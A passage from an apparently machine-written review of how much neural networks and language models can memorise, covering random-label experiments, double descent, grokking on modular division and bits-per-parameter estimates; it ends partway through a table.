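An algorithm's effect also depends on which property it encourages. When Göring and colleagues pushed apart the patterns of examples from the same class, test accuracy collapsed. They did not establish whether drawing the patterns closer together would improve accuracy.

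### Finding the boundaries

The three regimes seem to have attracted little follow-up. Later papers more often cite the finding that activation patterns resemble hash codes. For example, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) mentions it as an application to data compression.

They also prove that the average number of neighbours per region levels off as networks grow, approaching but never exceeding twice the number of inputs. This follows from the geometry of the regions and holds whether or not the network has learned anything.

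Göring and colleagues come closest to mapping a boundary, although they do not adopt the three regimes. They use an explicit threshold, a gap of three percentage points between K-NN and the network, so they do not have to decide what counts as "fairly good" accuracy on a hard dataset.

The experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 covered widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 1 to 12. The proposed explanation of the boundary uses a score, which is the pattern-based part of the network's preference for its chosen class divided by the typical size of the remaining part. Networks with the same score agreed about equally often with a classifier that used only the pattern-based part, whether the score came from width or depth. Model size needs at least two measures, such as width and depth, because the median score with one hidden layer stayed below 0.23 even at a width of 4,096,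 while many deeper networks scored above 4.

The boundary may also be less regular than it appears in the maps. In a separate check on SVHN with eight hidden layers, the gap between K-NN and the network was about 1 percentage point at a width of 256 but 4.6 points at a width of 1,024. With ten layers of width 1,024, it was 0.5 points. Each of these figures comes from a single network, so the differences may be due to chance, but the main maps also have only one network at each point.

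Göring and colleagues did not measure redundancy. They varied the number of training examples only for networks they already considered large enough, and usually stopped training at a fixed training accuracy. Their maps therefore do not show how the boundary moves with sample size or training time.

A full test on MNIST could combine the 23 widths and 14 sample sizes that He and colleagues used separately. With five random starts for each combination, this would take 1,610 small networks. Researchers could examine each one before training and at the same 14 points during training. They would need to:

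- measure redundancy on the same number of images for every network, since larger samples produce more repeats;
- give K-NN the same labelled reference images every time, so that networks trained on more data do not gain an unfair advantage;
- compare each network's categorisation accuracy with its own test accuracy and with its accuracy before training;
- repeat some runs with random labels, to separate the effect of more data from that of a harder task.

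Computing time should not be an obstacle. Göring and colleagues estimate that their whole project, which included many larger models, took about 400 hours on H100 graphics processors.

The researchers would also have to choose their thresholds in advance and check how much the boundaries depend on them. In the equal-likelihood baseline, lowering the redundancy threshold from 5% to 1% moves the boundary by two to three neurons. A much larger shift in real networks would suggest that the regimes are convenient labels for a gradual change. If the boundaries hardly moved, and redundancy and categorisation changed at the same point, the comparison with physical phases would be more convincing.

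## Experiments on how many examples a network fits and how long it takes

The most direct way to measure how much a network can store is to train it on larger and larger sets of examples until it can no longer fit them all. The result depends on the labels, the training procedure and the training time, as well as on the number of parameters. A network can need thousands of passes to fit data that would fill only half of its estimated capacity.

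### Early experiments with random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table also gives each network's test accuracy after training on true labels. None of these runs used data augmentation or weight decay.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
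|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 50.5% |

A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 classes.

These networks fit random labels. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, they should have failed if they could compute only simple functions. A limited range of functions therefore cannot be why they do well on true labels.

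The experiment did not find the limit of what the networks could store. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. Even the smallest network had 1.2 million parameters, so it had to store only about 0.14 bits per parameter to fit the labels.

Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. Networks started to converge sooner on images of pure noise than on photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another. The training procedure also mattered, since AlexNet failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay.

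In 2017, Arpit and colleagues replaced a varying share of the training images with noise and counted the epochs until a network fitted them all. Adding neurons shortened training and adding examples lengthened it, and both effects were stronger when more of the images were noise. Real images share patterns, so a new one is partly redundant, but the network has to learn each noise image separately.

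Arpit and colleagues also trained 100 networks for a single epoch each. With real data, most networks got the same examples right and the same ones wrong, whereas noise images were all about equally hard. They concluded that networks do not simply memorise real data, and that measures of effective capacity that ignore the data are unlikely to explain generalisation.

#### Larger datasets can need fewer passes

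A recent experiment complicates the finding that more noise takes more epochs. Attri and Guth trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. For a fairly wide network, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell as the dataset grew, even with random labels. It closely followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. With random labels, a was about 34.7 and b about 75,000, which gives 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000.

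Attri and Guth take this as a sign that unrelated examples help one another to be memorised, by a mechanism they have not identified. A simpler explanation may be that training on any dataset takes a fixed number of presentations to get started. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of times the network processes an image, an + b, and b was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. A larger dataset divides b among more images, so the average per image falls even though each additional image still takes the same 34.7 presentations.

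The decline cannot continue forever, because larger datasets also need larger networks. The width needed to memorise random labels within 100 epochs grew roughly as n^0.4. The number of parameters in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, so this corresponds to about n^0.8 parameters. Arpit and colleagues may have seen training slow down because their networks were closer to their limits.

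### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, turned the question of how much a network can fit into a single number. Let T be a training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs. Given a sample S of n labelled examples from a distribution D, it produces a classifier T(S). The effective model complexity, or EMC, is the largest sample size at which the average training error is at most ε:

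EMC(T) = max { n : the average of Error_S(T(S)) over samples S of size n is at most ε }

Nakkiran and colleagues used ε = 0.1, so a procedure can count as fitting a sample even if it gets 10% of it wrong. They had no principled way to choose this value.

Unlike memorisation capacity, EMC depends on the weights that training finds for typical samples with their actual labels, so corrupting some of the labels lowers it.

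The comparison between EMC and the number of training examples defines three regimes. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesised that each responds differently to a change that raises EMC, such as widening the network or training it for longer:

| Regime | EMC compared with the number of examples n | Effect of raising EMC on test error |
|---|---|---|
| Under-parameterised | Well below n | Falls |
| Critically parameterised | Close to n | May fall or rise |
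| Over-parameterised | Well above n | Falls |

The names are slightly misleading, because a network with far more parameters than examples still counts as under-parameterised early in training. Nakkiran and colleagues also did not define "well below" and "well above". Still, researchers can place a single training procedure on this scale by finding its EMC, whereas the expressive regimes of He and colleagues depend on correlations across many networks.

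### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model becomes more complex, because the model first captures real patterns and then starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error falls a second time once the model is large enough to fit its training data easily. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the effect in 2018. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Manfred Opper about three decades earlier and shows that it also occurs in linear models.

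Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent along three axes.

**Model size.** "Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) describes ResNet-18 image classifiers of different widths, trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels wrong. The first layer had up to the standard 64 channels, and the later layers scaled with it. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could only just fit the training set, and fell again. With correct labels, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10, but there was still a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

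With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the test error of a large ResNet-18 fell during training, rose as the network approached a perfect fit, and then fell again. The error of a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data fell and then rose, so it was best to stop its training early. The error of the smallest networks fell throughout. In some runs with 10% of the labels wrong, the error was lower at the end of training than at the first minimum.

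**Sample size.** Transformers learned to translate German into English from either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences, over 80,000 updates. The larger sample usually gave better results, but fitting it required a larger model, so the peak in test loss moved towards larger models. As a result, models of some intermediate sizes did worse when trained on 4.5 times as much data.

The peak's position is easiest to check in a model with a fixed, random first layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. Such a model can fit as many examples as it has random features. With 1,000 features, Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak at about 1,000 training examples.

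#### Why the error peaks

A model that can only just fit its data has essentially one way to do so, which may be very sensitive to errors in the labels. Suppose the correct label is always 0, and a straight line has to fit two training points. The point at x = 1 is correctly labeled 0, but the point at x = 1.1 is labeled 0.1. The only line through both is y = x − 1. At x = 5 it predicts 4, an error 40 times as large as the one in the label.

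A constant, which has one parameter instead of two, would predict 0.05 everywhere. A model with many more parameters than points could fit both labels with a small bump around the wrong one. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same research, says that gradient descent tends to find such solutions in large models, for reasons that were not yet understood.

This explanation also fits an experiment in which Nakkiran and colleagues trained five networks, each with a different set of wrong labels, and had them vote on every test image. Voting reduced the error most around the peak, as expected if networks there make large mistakes that depend on which labels happen to be wrong.

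#### How much it matters in practice

Most of these effects disappear if training stops at the best moment. If training stops before a network fits its training data, the network stays in the under-parameterised regime. In at least one case, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, the peak remained even with ideal stopping.

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear when researchers compare language models or vision transformers of different sizes, and early stopping may be part of the reason. Double descent is therefore more useful for understanding how networks behave near their capacity limit than for choosing the size of a modern language model.

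### How many examples networks fit per parameter

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured a stricter version of EMC. They trained a network on a small sample. If it classified every example correctly, they started again from new random weights with a larger sample. If it failed, they gave it three more attempts. The network's EMC was the largest sample size it fit perfectly. Accepting 98% training accuracy instead of 100% made no significant difference.

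A network might fail to fit its examples only because training stopped too soon. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore continued training until the loss had stopped falling for ten epochs and its gradient was close to zero. They also checked the curvature of the loss to make sure that training had reached a minimum and not a saddle point, where the loss could still fall in some direction. Their results describe what training achieves regardless of how long it takes.

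Standard image collections were too small for the larger networks, so most experiments used 20 million artificial images in ten classes, made with an image generator.

Networks fitted considerably fewer randomly labelled images than they had parameters, and the number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. When the labels were correct, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters, but fully connected networks did not. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples is therefore not enough to tell whether a network can fit them.

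The convolutional networks also fitted the most images when the labels were random, so better generalisation does not fully explain their advantage. At a given number of parameters, deeper networks fitted more images than wider ones with both kinds of labels. This agrees qualitatively with the theorems showing that deep networks can memorise examples with fewer parameters.

When the labels were correct, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, fitted more images than networks trained with gradient descent on the whole training set at once. This may be surprising, because researchers often credit the randomness with preventing overfitting. The advantage disappeared with random labels, so it probably came from finding solutions that generalise.

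#### Bits do not fully explain the limit

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into smaller numbers of groups and found that random labels were easier to fit with more classes, while correct labels were harder. The result for random labels is the opposite of what we would expect if storage space were the only limit. A network should then be able to fit fewer random labels when there are more classes, because each one carries more bits.

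Their explanation is that, with few classes, random labelling forces a network to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike. In these experiments, the network's inductive bias seems to have mattered more than the number of bits.

They also found that networks with 8-bit parameters, instead of the usual 32-bit ones, fitted about one randomly labelled image for every four parameters. With ten classes, that is about 0.83 bits per parameter, or roughly a tenth of each parameter's 8 bits.

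The evidence on noise images is mixed. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that both fully connected and convolutional networks could fit more noise images than photographs with random labels. Attri and Guth found that noise images needed wider networks. But they trained for only 100 epochs, and training on noise was sometimes unstable, so some of their networks might have fit the images with more time or different settings.

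#### A link to generalisation

For each network, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated how many more examples it could fit with correct labels than with random ones, as a percentage. The larger this percentage, the smaller the gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. A network's capacity for random labels is a poor guide to how well it will generalise, but comparing it with the capacity for correct labels may be more useful.

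### Memorisation time in small transformers

Transformers can also fit large datasets quickly when the data has some structure. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), transformers were trained to predict each item in sequences of linked items. They predicted every item correctly for 20,000 sequences, and more than 99.5% of items for 50,000 and 100,000 sequences. Their progress levelled off within 150 epochs. Since such sequences contain patterns, these results do not show how much the transformers memorised and how much they predicted from the patterns.

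In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured separately how many examples a network fits and how long it takes to fit them. They wanted to predict when a model would show grokking, or delayed generalisation, which Alethea Power and colleagues first described in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic problems.

The task was division modulo a prime number p, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Modulo 7, for example, 3/4 is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. There are p(p − 1) such problems, and Song and Ye trained on a random half of them and tested on the rest.

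The experiments used transformers with two layers and one attention head, and varied the number of parameters by changing the width. Training used strong weight decay and lasted up to 5,000 epochs.

#### Capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter

Song and Ye first measured capacity with the method of Morris and colleagues. They trained models on random sequences with random labels, each drawn from V possible tokens. If a trained model gives the correct label yᵢ for input xᵢ a probability of p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the amount it has memorised, in bits, is

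M = the sum over all examples of log₂ V + log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A model that guesses uniformly scores zero, and a perfect one scores log₂ V bits per example. For each model size, Song and Ye increased the number of examples from 1,000 to 9,300 and took the highest score. This maximum rose by 0.785 bits per additional parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825.

The estimate comes from only six model sizes, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, but Song and Ye then applied it to models with as many as two million. The estimate also depends on the training settings, and studies of larger language models report higher figures.

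#### The memorisation-time law

The capacity fraction f is the information in a dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity. For n random labels and a model with P parameters,

f = n log₂ V / (0.785 P)

Song and Ye recorded how many epochs each model took to reach 99% training accuracy on random data. They used ten dataset sizes, which matched the division problems for the ten primes from 97 to 139. When they plotted the time against f, the points for all the datasets fell roughly on one curve:

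memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.1 f) epochs

The fit covers capacity fractions f from 0.018 to 0.513. It gives about 37 epochs (12.07 × e^1.11) at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 epochs (12.07 × e^5.55) at f = 0.5. Each increase of 0.1 in f roughly triples the number of epochs.

For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, and random labels for them contain about 43,300 bits. A model with 552,000 parameters would have a capacity fraction of 0.1, and one with 110,000 parameters a fraction of 0.5. The smaller model takes about 85 times as many epochs to memorise the labels. If the computation per epoch is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model needs about 17 times as much computation in total.

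The formula probably understates training time at higher capacity fractions, because Song and Ye left out the slowest runs, the 1,076 that did not finish within 5,000 epochs. When they allowed more time at a capacity fraction of 0.49, two runs finished after 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, about four times what the formula gives. At fractions of 0.56 and 0.60, none of the four runs finished within 30,000 epochs, although the models should have had spare capacity.

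#### Why the time might grow exponentially

Song and Ye suggest that examples interfere with one another because the network fits them all with the same parameters. An update that improves the fit to one example may worsen the fit to others, and correcting this undoes part of the update.

In their simplified model, an update is a direction in a space with P dimensions, one for each parameter. Protecting each stored example removes c randomly chosen dimensions from the update, which leaves on average a fraction 1 − c/P of its squared length. After n examples, the remaining fraction is

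(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nc/P)

If learning speed is proportional to what remains, memorisation time grows as exp(nc/P). For a given set of possible labels, n/P is proportional to the capacity fraction, which gives the law its exponential form.

Setting c to V − 1 produces exponents between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the measured ones. But Song and Ye chose this value after seeing the data and did not check whether real examples constrain updates in random directions. The exponent also changed with the batch size, so 11.1 is not a universal constant.

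### Three regimes and the onset of grokking

Song and Ye observe three regimes on the division task as model size increases. The smallest models underfit, with low accuracy on both training and test problems. Somewhat larger models generalise immediately, reaching high test accuracy no later than high training accuracy. Still larger models memorise the training problems first and generalise later, a pattern called grokking.

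For p = 113, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise its training set, but grokking does not seem to begin at that size. Slightly smaller models could already solve both the training and the test problems, so they must have found a solution more compact than a list of answers.

But models well above this size still generalise immediately. A model with 110,000 parameters has about twice the capacity it needs, but would take around 3,100 epochs to memorise random labels. Song and Ye's formula for generalisation time gives about 240 epochs for the same model. The model therefore learns the rule long before it could have memorised the answers, and once the rule fits the training problems, memorising them gains little.

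The order reverses at 554,000 parameters. The law predicts that a model of this size would memorise random labels in about 37 epochs. In one run on the division task, a model of this size reached 99% training accuracy at about epoch 55 and 99% test accuracy at about epoch 95.

#### What the models learn

Division modulo a prime p has a short solution that works like logarithms. Every nonzero number modulo p is a power of a single number g, so if a = gⁱ and b = gʲ, then a/b = gⁱ⁻ʲ. A model can turn division into subtraction by representing numbers as periodic functions of their exponents.

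Song and Ye found signs of such waves in ten trained models, and a few of the waves accounted for most of what the models had learned. Removing the four to nine strongest waves from the output weights cut the median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%. Keeping only those waves, out of about 50, left the median accuracy at 94.0%.

#### Predicting where grokking begins

Song and Ye predicted that grokking would begin at the crossing point, the model size where memorisation becomes faster than generalisation. Across the ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though the actual sizes were typically about 32% smaller. The crossing point also provided information that the capacity estimate alone did not.

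In a later experiment with p = 151, a model needed about 105,000 parameters for its estimated capacity to match the training set. The two times crossed at about 870,000 parameters, and consistent grokking began at about 790,000.

The comparison is not fully independent, because Song and Ye measured generalisation time and grokking on the same task runs. They also define grokking broadly. A model size qualifies if all ten of its runs reach 98% test accuracy after 99% training accuracy, even if the delay is a single epoch. When they repeated runs at 24 model sizes, the shortest delay at each size was between 0 and 16 epochs, much shorter than the delays that made grokking famous.

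### The critical prime

To predict what would happen with larger primes, Song and Ye fitted one formula to each of the two times:

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × exp(15.5 f)

The second formula has different constants from the earlier law because they fitted it separately, to higher capacity fractions.

According to these formulas, memorisation time falls steeply as models grow but levels off at about three epochs, while generalisation time keeps falling. Memorisation is therefore faster than generalisation only in a middle range of model sizes. A larger prime p gives a larger training set, so memorisation becomes fast only in larger models, which also generalise faster. The middle range therefore shrinks as p grows, and disappears at p ≈ 167.9 (95% interval 149 to 193). For larger primes, no model of any size should consistently grok.

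Song and Ye tested this on primes up to 199, with ten runs at each model size. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. Between the predicted limit and 193, all ten runs had a delay in five cases: three model sizes at 173, one at 181 and one at 191.

They also tried smaller training sets at p = 197, which contain less information to memorise and so should bring grokking back. Grokking did return when they trained on 40%, 30% and 25% of the problems instead of half, beginning at about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 parameters, respectively.

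The tests support a gradual weakening of grokking as primes grow, but not a sharp cut-off at 168. At p = 197, one model size had a delay in eight of its ten runs, so it would have counted as grokking under a less demanding definition. When Song and Ye measured both times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, the average times still crossed, although according to the formulas they should not. The formulas also place the limit at a capacity fraction of 0.07, well below the range used to fit the memorisation formula.

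### Limits of modular arithmetic

Modular division follows one exact rule without noise, so a model that finds the rule can answer every question. This makes it easy to tell when a model has generalised. Most real tasks mix regularities with exceptions and isolated facts, so a model may generalise on one part of the data while memorising another.

A larger prime p means more training problems, more possible answers and a larger vocabulary, so the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of the other two.

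The random datasets contain the same number of bits as the division problems but differ in form. Every division problem has the same division sign and equals sign, while the random sequences can have any token in any position. A model may therefore take a different amount of time to memorise the random data than it would need to memorise the actual division table. Song and Ye also could not isolate generalisation perfectly, since a model may memorise some of its training problems while learning the rule.

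The evidence for the prediction in other settings is uneven. When Song and Ye changed the share of problems used for training, the prediction ranked model sizes well, but the gap between predicted and actual sizes varied with the settings. When they varied the number of layers, only two of 25 combinations allowed a comparison. They hope to extend the method to more natural tasks, but they would first have to define what it means for a model to have generalised on those tasks.

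## Measurements of the information stored in language models

Song and Ye's tiny transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. Most measurements on larger language models fall between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. Part of that variation comes from differences in how researchers count bits and parameters, so the counting methods need as much attention as the results.

### Calculating stored bits from probabilities

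The calculation used earlier for coin flips also works for tokens. A token that the model gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, and the sum over a sequence is its code length. The stored information is the number of bits the sequence takes without the model minus this code length.

Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to write down, so a sequence takes 704. Suppose a trained model gives 60 of the tokens in one sequence a probability of 1/2 and the other four a probability of 1/1,024. Then

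code length = 60 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 100 bits

stored information = 704 − 100 = 604 bits

The method gives credit for partial memory, and it does not require the model to recite the sequence.

Even perfect memorization falls short of 704 bits, because the model cannot predict which of the 16,384 equally likely sequences will appear. Singling one out takes 14 bits, which leaves at most 690.

### Random sequences

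Morris and colleagues trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on larger and larger sets of these sequences. Training lasted a million updates of 2,048 sequences each. The total information stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at an amount that depended on the size of the model. The largest model in their table, with 6.86 million parameters, levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. This equals the content of about 35,700 sequences.

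Across 16 combinations of width and depth, models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when trained in a 16-bit number format and 3.83 when trained in a 32-bit format. Doubling the bits used for each parameter increased the information stored by only 9%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter. The often-quoted figure of 3.6 comes from a straight line fitted to capacity against parameter count.

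Depth made little difference. The 16-bit models averaged 3.54 bits per parameter with one layer, 3.76 with two and 3.30 with eight, so these results show no sign of the advantage that deep networks have in the memorisation theorems.

On the largest datasets, the total information stored fell below the plateau. Each sequence appears only 256 times in a million updates when the dataset has 8 million sequences, compared with about 57,000 times when it has 35,700. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have brought the runs on the largest datasets closer to capacity.

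### Real text

Subtracting a model's code length from a fixed 11 bits per token measures memorisation only for random data. In ordinary text, a model can predict many words from grammar and general knowledge without having stored the passage. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage's code length is 200 bits under the reference model and 150 bits under the model being studied, the difference of 50 bits counts as memorised. If the model being studied gives a code length of 230 bits instead, the memorised amount is zero.

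They trained models on 64-token passages from the web, after carefully removing duplicates. As the dataset grew, the total amount the models memorised rose until the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and then fell. Loss on new text, which had been getting worse, started to improve at about the same point (the double descent described earlier). One theory they mention is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to use what the passages have in common.

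Morris and colleagues also tested whether they could extract training passages from the models by supplying the first 32 tokens of each passage. Models trained on very small datasets completed every passage correctly. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for passages the model had never seen. They attribute all the successful completions at that point to generalisation.

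#### Detecting training examples

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular passage was in a model's training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts the passage unusually well. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the attack's success from the ratio of capacity to dataset size, and tested it on two larger models. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

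For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the formula predicted a score of 0.95 on 18.9 million passages and 0.55 on 170.7 million. The measured scores were 0.96 and 0.55. Predictions in the middle of the range were less accurate. Where the formula predicted 0.75, the two models scored 0.71 and 0.66.

The larger of those datasets contains only about seven tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 per parameter. Their formula predicts that this kind of attack will fail for a typical passage in such a dataset. The prediction applies less clearly to passages that occur many times, because they removed duplicates from their own data.

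### Facts in synthetic biographies

Random sequences are unnatural to learn, so *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how many facts a model can learn from ordinary sentences. The training data were short English biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work.

Since the facts are random, their information content is known. A birth date has 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and a choice from 300 universities contains 8.2 bits. The employer determines the place of work, which therefore adds no information. Each person's facts contain 47.6 bits in total, including the pronoun but not the name. The names also contain information, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. For N people, this adds about log₂(160,000,000/N) bits per person, or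 7.3 bits when N is a million.

A phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" adds nothing to the count. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the model's loss only on the tokens that express a name or a fact. If the total loss is L₁ bits on a person's name and L₂ bits on the other facts, both averaged over all N people, then

bits per parameter = N × (log₂ 160,000,000 − L₁ + 47.6 − L₂) / P

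where P is the number of parameters. A model that knew everything about a million people would store about 55 million bits.

#### Exposures

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. This held for GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and width and depth had little effect. Models learned nearly all the facts when storing them required at most 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 31 million parameters should be enough to store the facts about a million people.

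After 100 exposures, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact during training, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages might include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and only one to an obscure birthday.

Each exposure in the main experiment used new wording, drawn from 50 sentence templates per attribute. Repeating one fixed biography 1,000 times gave slightly lower capacity, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to models wasting space on sentence structures. Rewording also allowed models to answer questions about the people, after further training on questions and answers, instead of only completing familiar sentences.

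#### Architecture

With 1,000 exposures, the more recent LLaMA and Mistral transformer designs reached about the same capacity as GPT-2, as did a GPT-2 with all its feed-forward layers removed. With 100 exposures, LLaMA and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and the model without feed-forward layers stored more than 1.5 times less. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the LLaMA result to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. The designs seem to differ more in how fast they store facts than in how many they can hold.

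They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, yet its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. Parameters that are not used for one token can evidently store facts used for another. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two mixture-of-experts models that retained their knowledge of rare words well under heavy compression.

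#### Junk data

Language models store far less useful knowledge when most of their training text is junk. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of one part biographies to seven parts junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. More exposures made up for much of the loss, but even with 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk stored 1.3 times less than models trained without it for 100 exposures.

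Starting every useful biography with the same special token was more effective, reducing the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers never told the models what the token meant. They compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they say is more than the knowledge in all of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The comparison is a guess, based on their estimate that those sources contain 20.5 billion words and their assumption that each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average.

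### Storage and numerical precision

Companies often quantise a trained model, which means rounding its parameters to fewer bits to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the parameters. Rounding to 8 bits had a negligible effect on stored knowledge, even in models filled to 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

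In principle, 4 bits are more than enough to hold 2 bits of knowledge, but the models were not trained to store information in a form that survives rounding. Other quantisation methods might preserve more of it.

Low precision damages some kinds of knowledge more than others. *Linger and Lose* (2026) studied models trained on facts about invented people, including ternary models, whose weights each have one of three values and so hold at most 1.58 bits. Some of the low-precision models lost most of what they had stored about individuals. At 10 million parameters, they retained 20% by one measure and 24% by another, but their knowledge of the sentence templates was unharmed. *Saying, Not Knowing* similarly reports that small models still use rare words after aggressive quantisation but can no longer define them.

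### Width, depth and careful tuning

Allen-Zhu and Li, and Morris and colleagues, found that the information a language model stores grows in proportion to its number of parameters. A transformer with ideal weights, however, could memorise N labels with only about √N parameters. Basareh and colleagues suspected that storage would grow faster than the number of parameters if models were trained better.

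The task uses facts with three parts, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each dataset has n entities and three relations, with one fact for every pair of entity and relation, so there are N = 3n facts. The answer in each fact is drawn at random from the n entities, so each fact is worth log₂ n bits. Every entity and relation has its own token. A model passes only if its top prediction is right for all N facts.

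For each dataset, the researchers searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could pass. Training ran for up to 40,000 updates, each using the whole dataset, so there were up to 40,000 exposures per fact. An automated search tried 60 combinations of settings for each of two learning-rate schedules.

From 45 facts to 49,920, the minimum width rose only from about 3 to 19. The best fit was

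minimum width ≈ 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

so doubling a large dataset adds about two to the width. Statistical tests rejected a power law, but only because of the largest datasets. With data up to 6,240 facts, they could not tell the two apart.

#### The effect of tuning

When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, the minimum width grew roughly as N^0.75. The number of parameters outside the embedding table grows with the square of the width, so it increased as about N^1.5. This is worse than the proportional growth other studies had found.

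Tuning also determined whether models could exploit patterns in the facts. In one dataset the relations were symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half the facts implied the other half. Fully tuned models needed less width for this dataset than for random facts, but models with limited tuning needed just as much.

With randomly drawn batches, an unlucky draw could cause a spike in the loss that took many updates to reverse. Using the whole dataset for every update removed these spikes and lowered the minimum width.

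These results cast doubt on forecasts from experiments with less training. According to Basareh and colleagues, Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. But Lu's team trained their models for 50 to 200 epochs, and their own analysis suggested that recall kept improving for up to 1,000 epochs.

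#### Adding layers

In a second experiment, Basareh and colleagues fixed the width at 8 and searched for the largest dataset that a model could memorise completely. This dataset contained 730 facts for a model with one layer, 2,560 for four layers and 4,850 for 16 layers, so increasing the number of layers 16-fold increased the number of facts stored less than sevenfold.

The deeper models may not have reached their limit. Models with two or more layers typically needed 77% to 91% of the permitted updates to succeed, compared with 51% for one-layer models, and their training was less stable.

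### Counting the embedding table

A model's width can grow only logarithmically with the number of facts while its storage stays proportional to its number of parameters, because the parameter count includes the embedding table. This table has a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the length of a row is the model's width. Each entity has its own token, so the table gains a row for every three facts.

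The largest dataset has 16,640 entities and three relations, and the narrowest successful model has a width of 19:

- embedding table: 16,643 × 19 = 316,217 parameters
- everything else: 12 × 19² + 15 × 19 = 4,617 parameters
- information in the facts: 49,920 × log₂ 16,640 ≈ 700,000 bits
- bits per parameter: 700,000 / 320,834 ≈ 2.18

The embedding table contains 99% of the parameters and must hold most of the information. Even at 32 bits each, the other 4,617 parameters could store at most about 148,000 bits, roughly a fifth of the total.

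| Facts | Minimum width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
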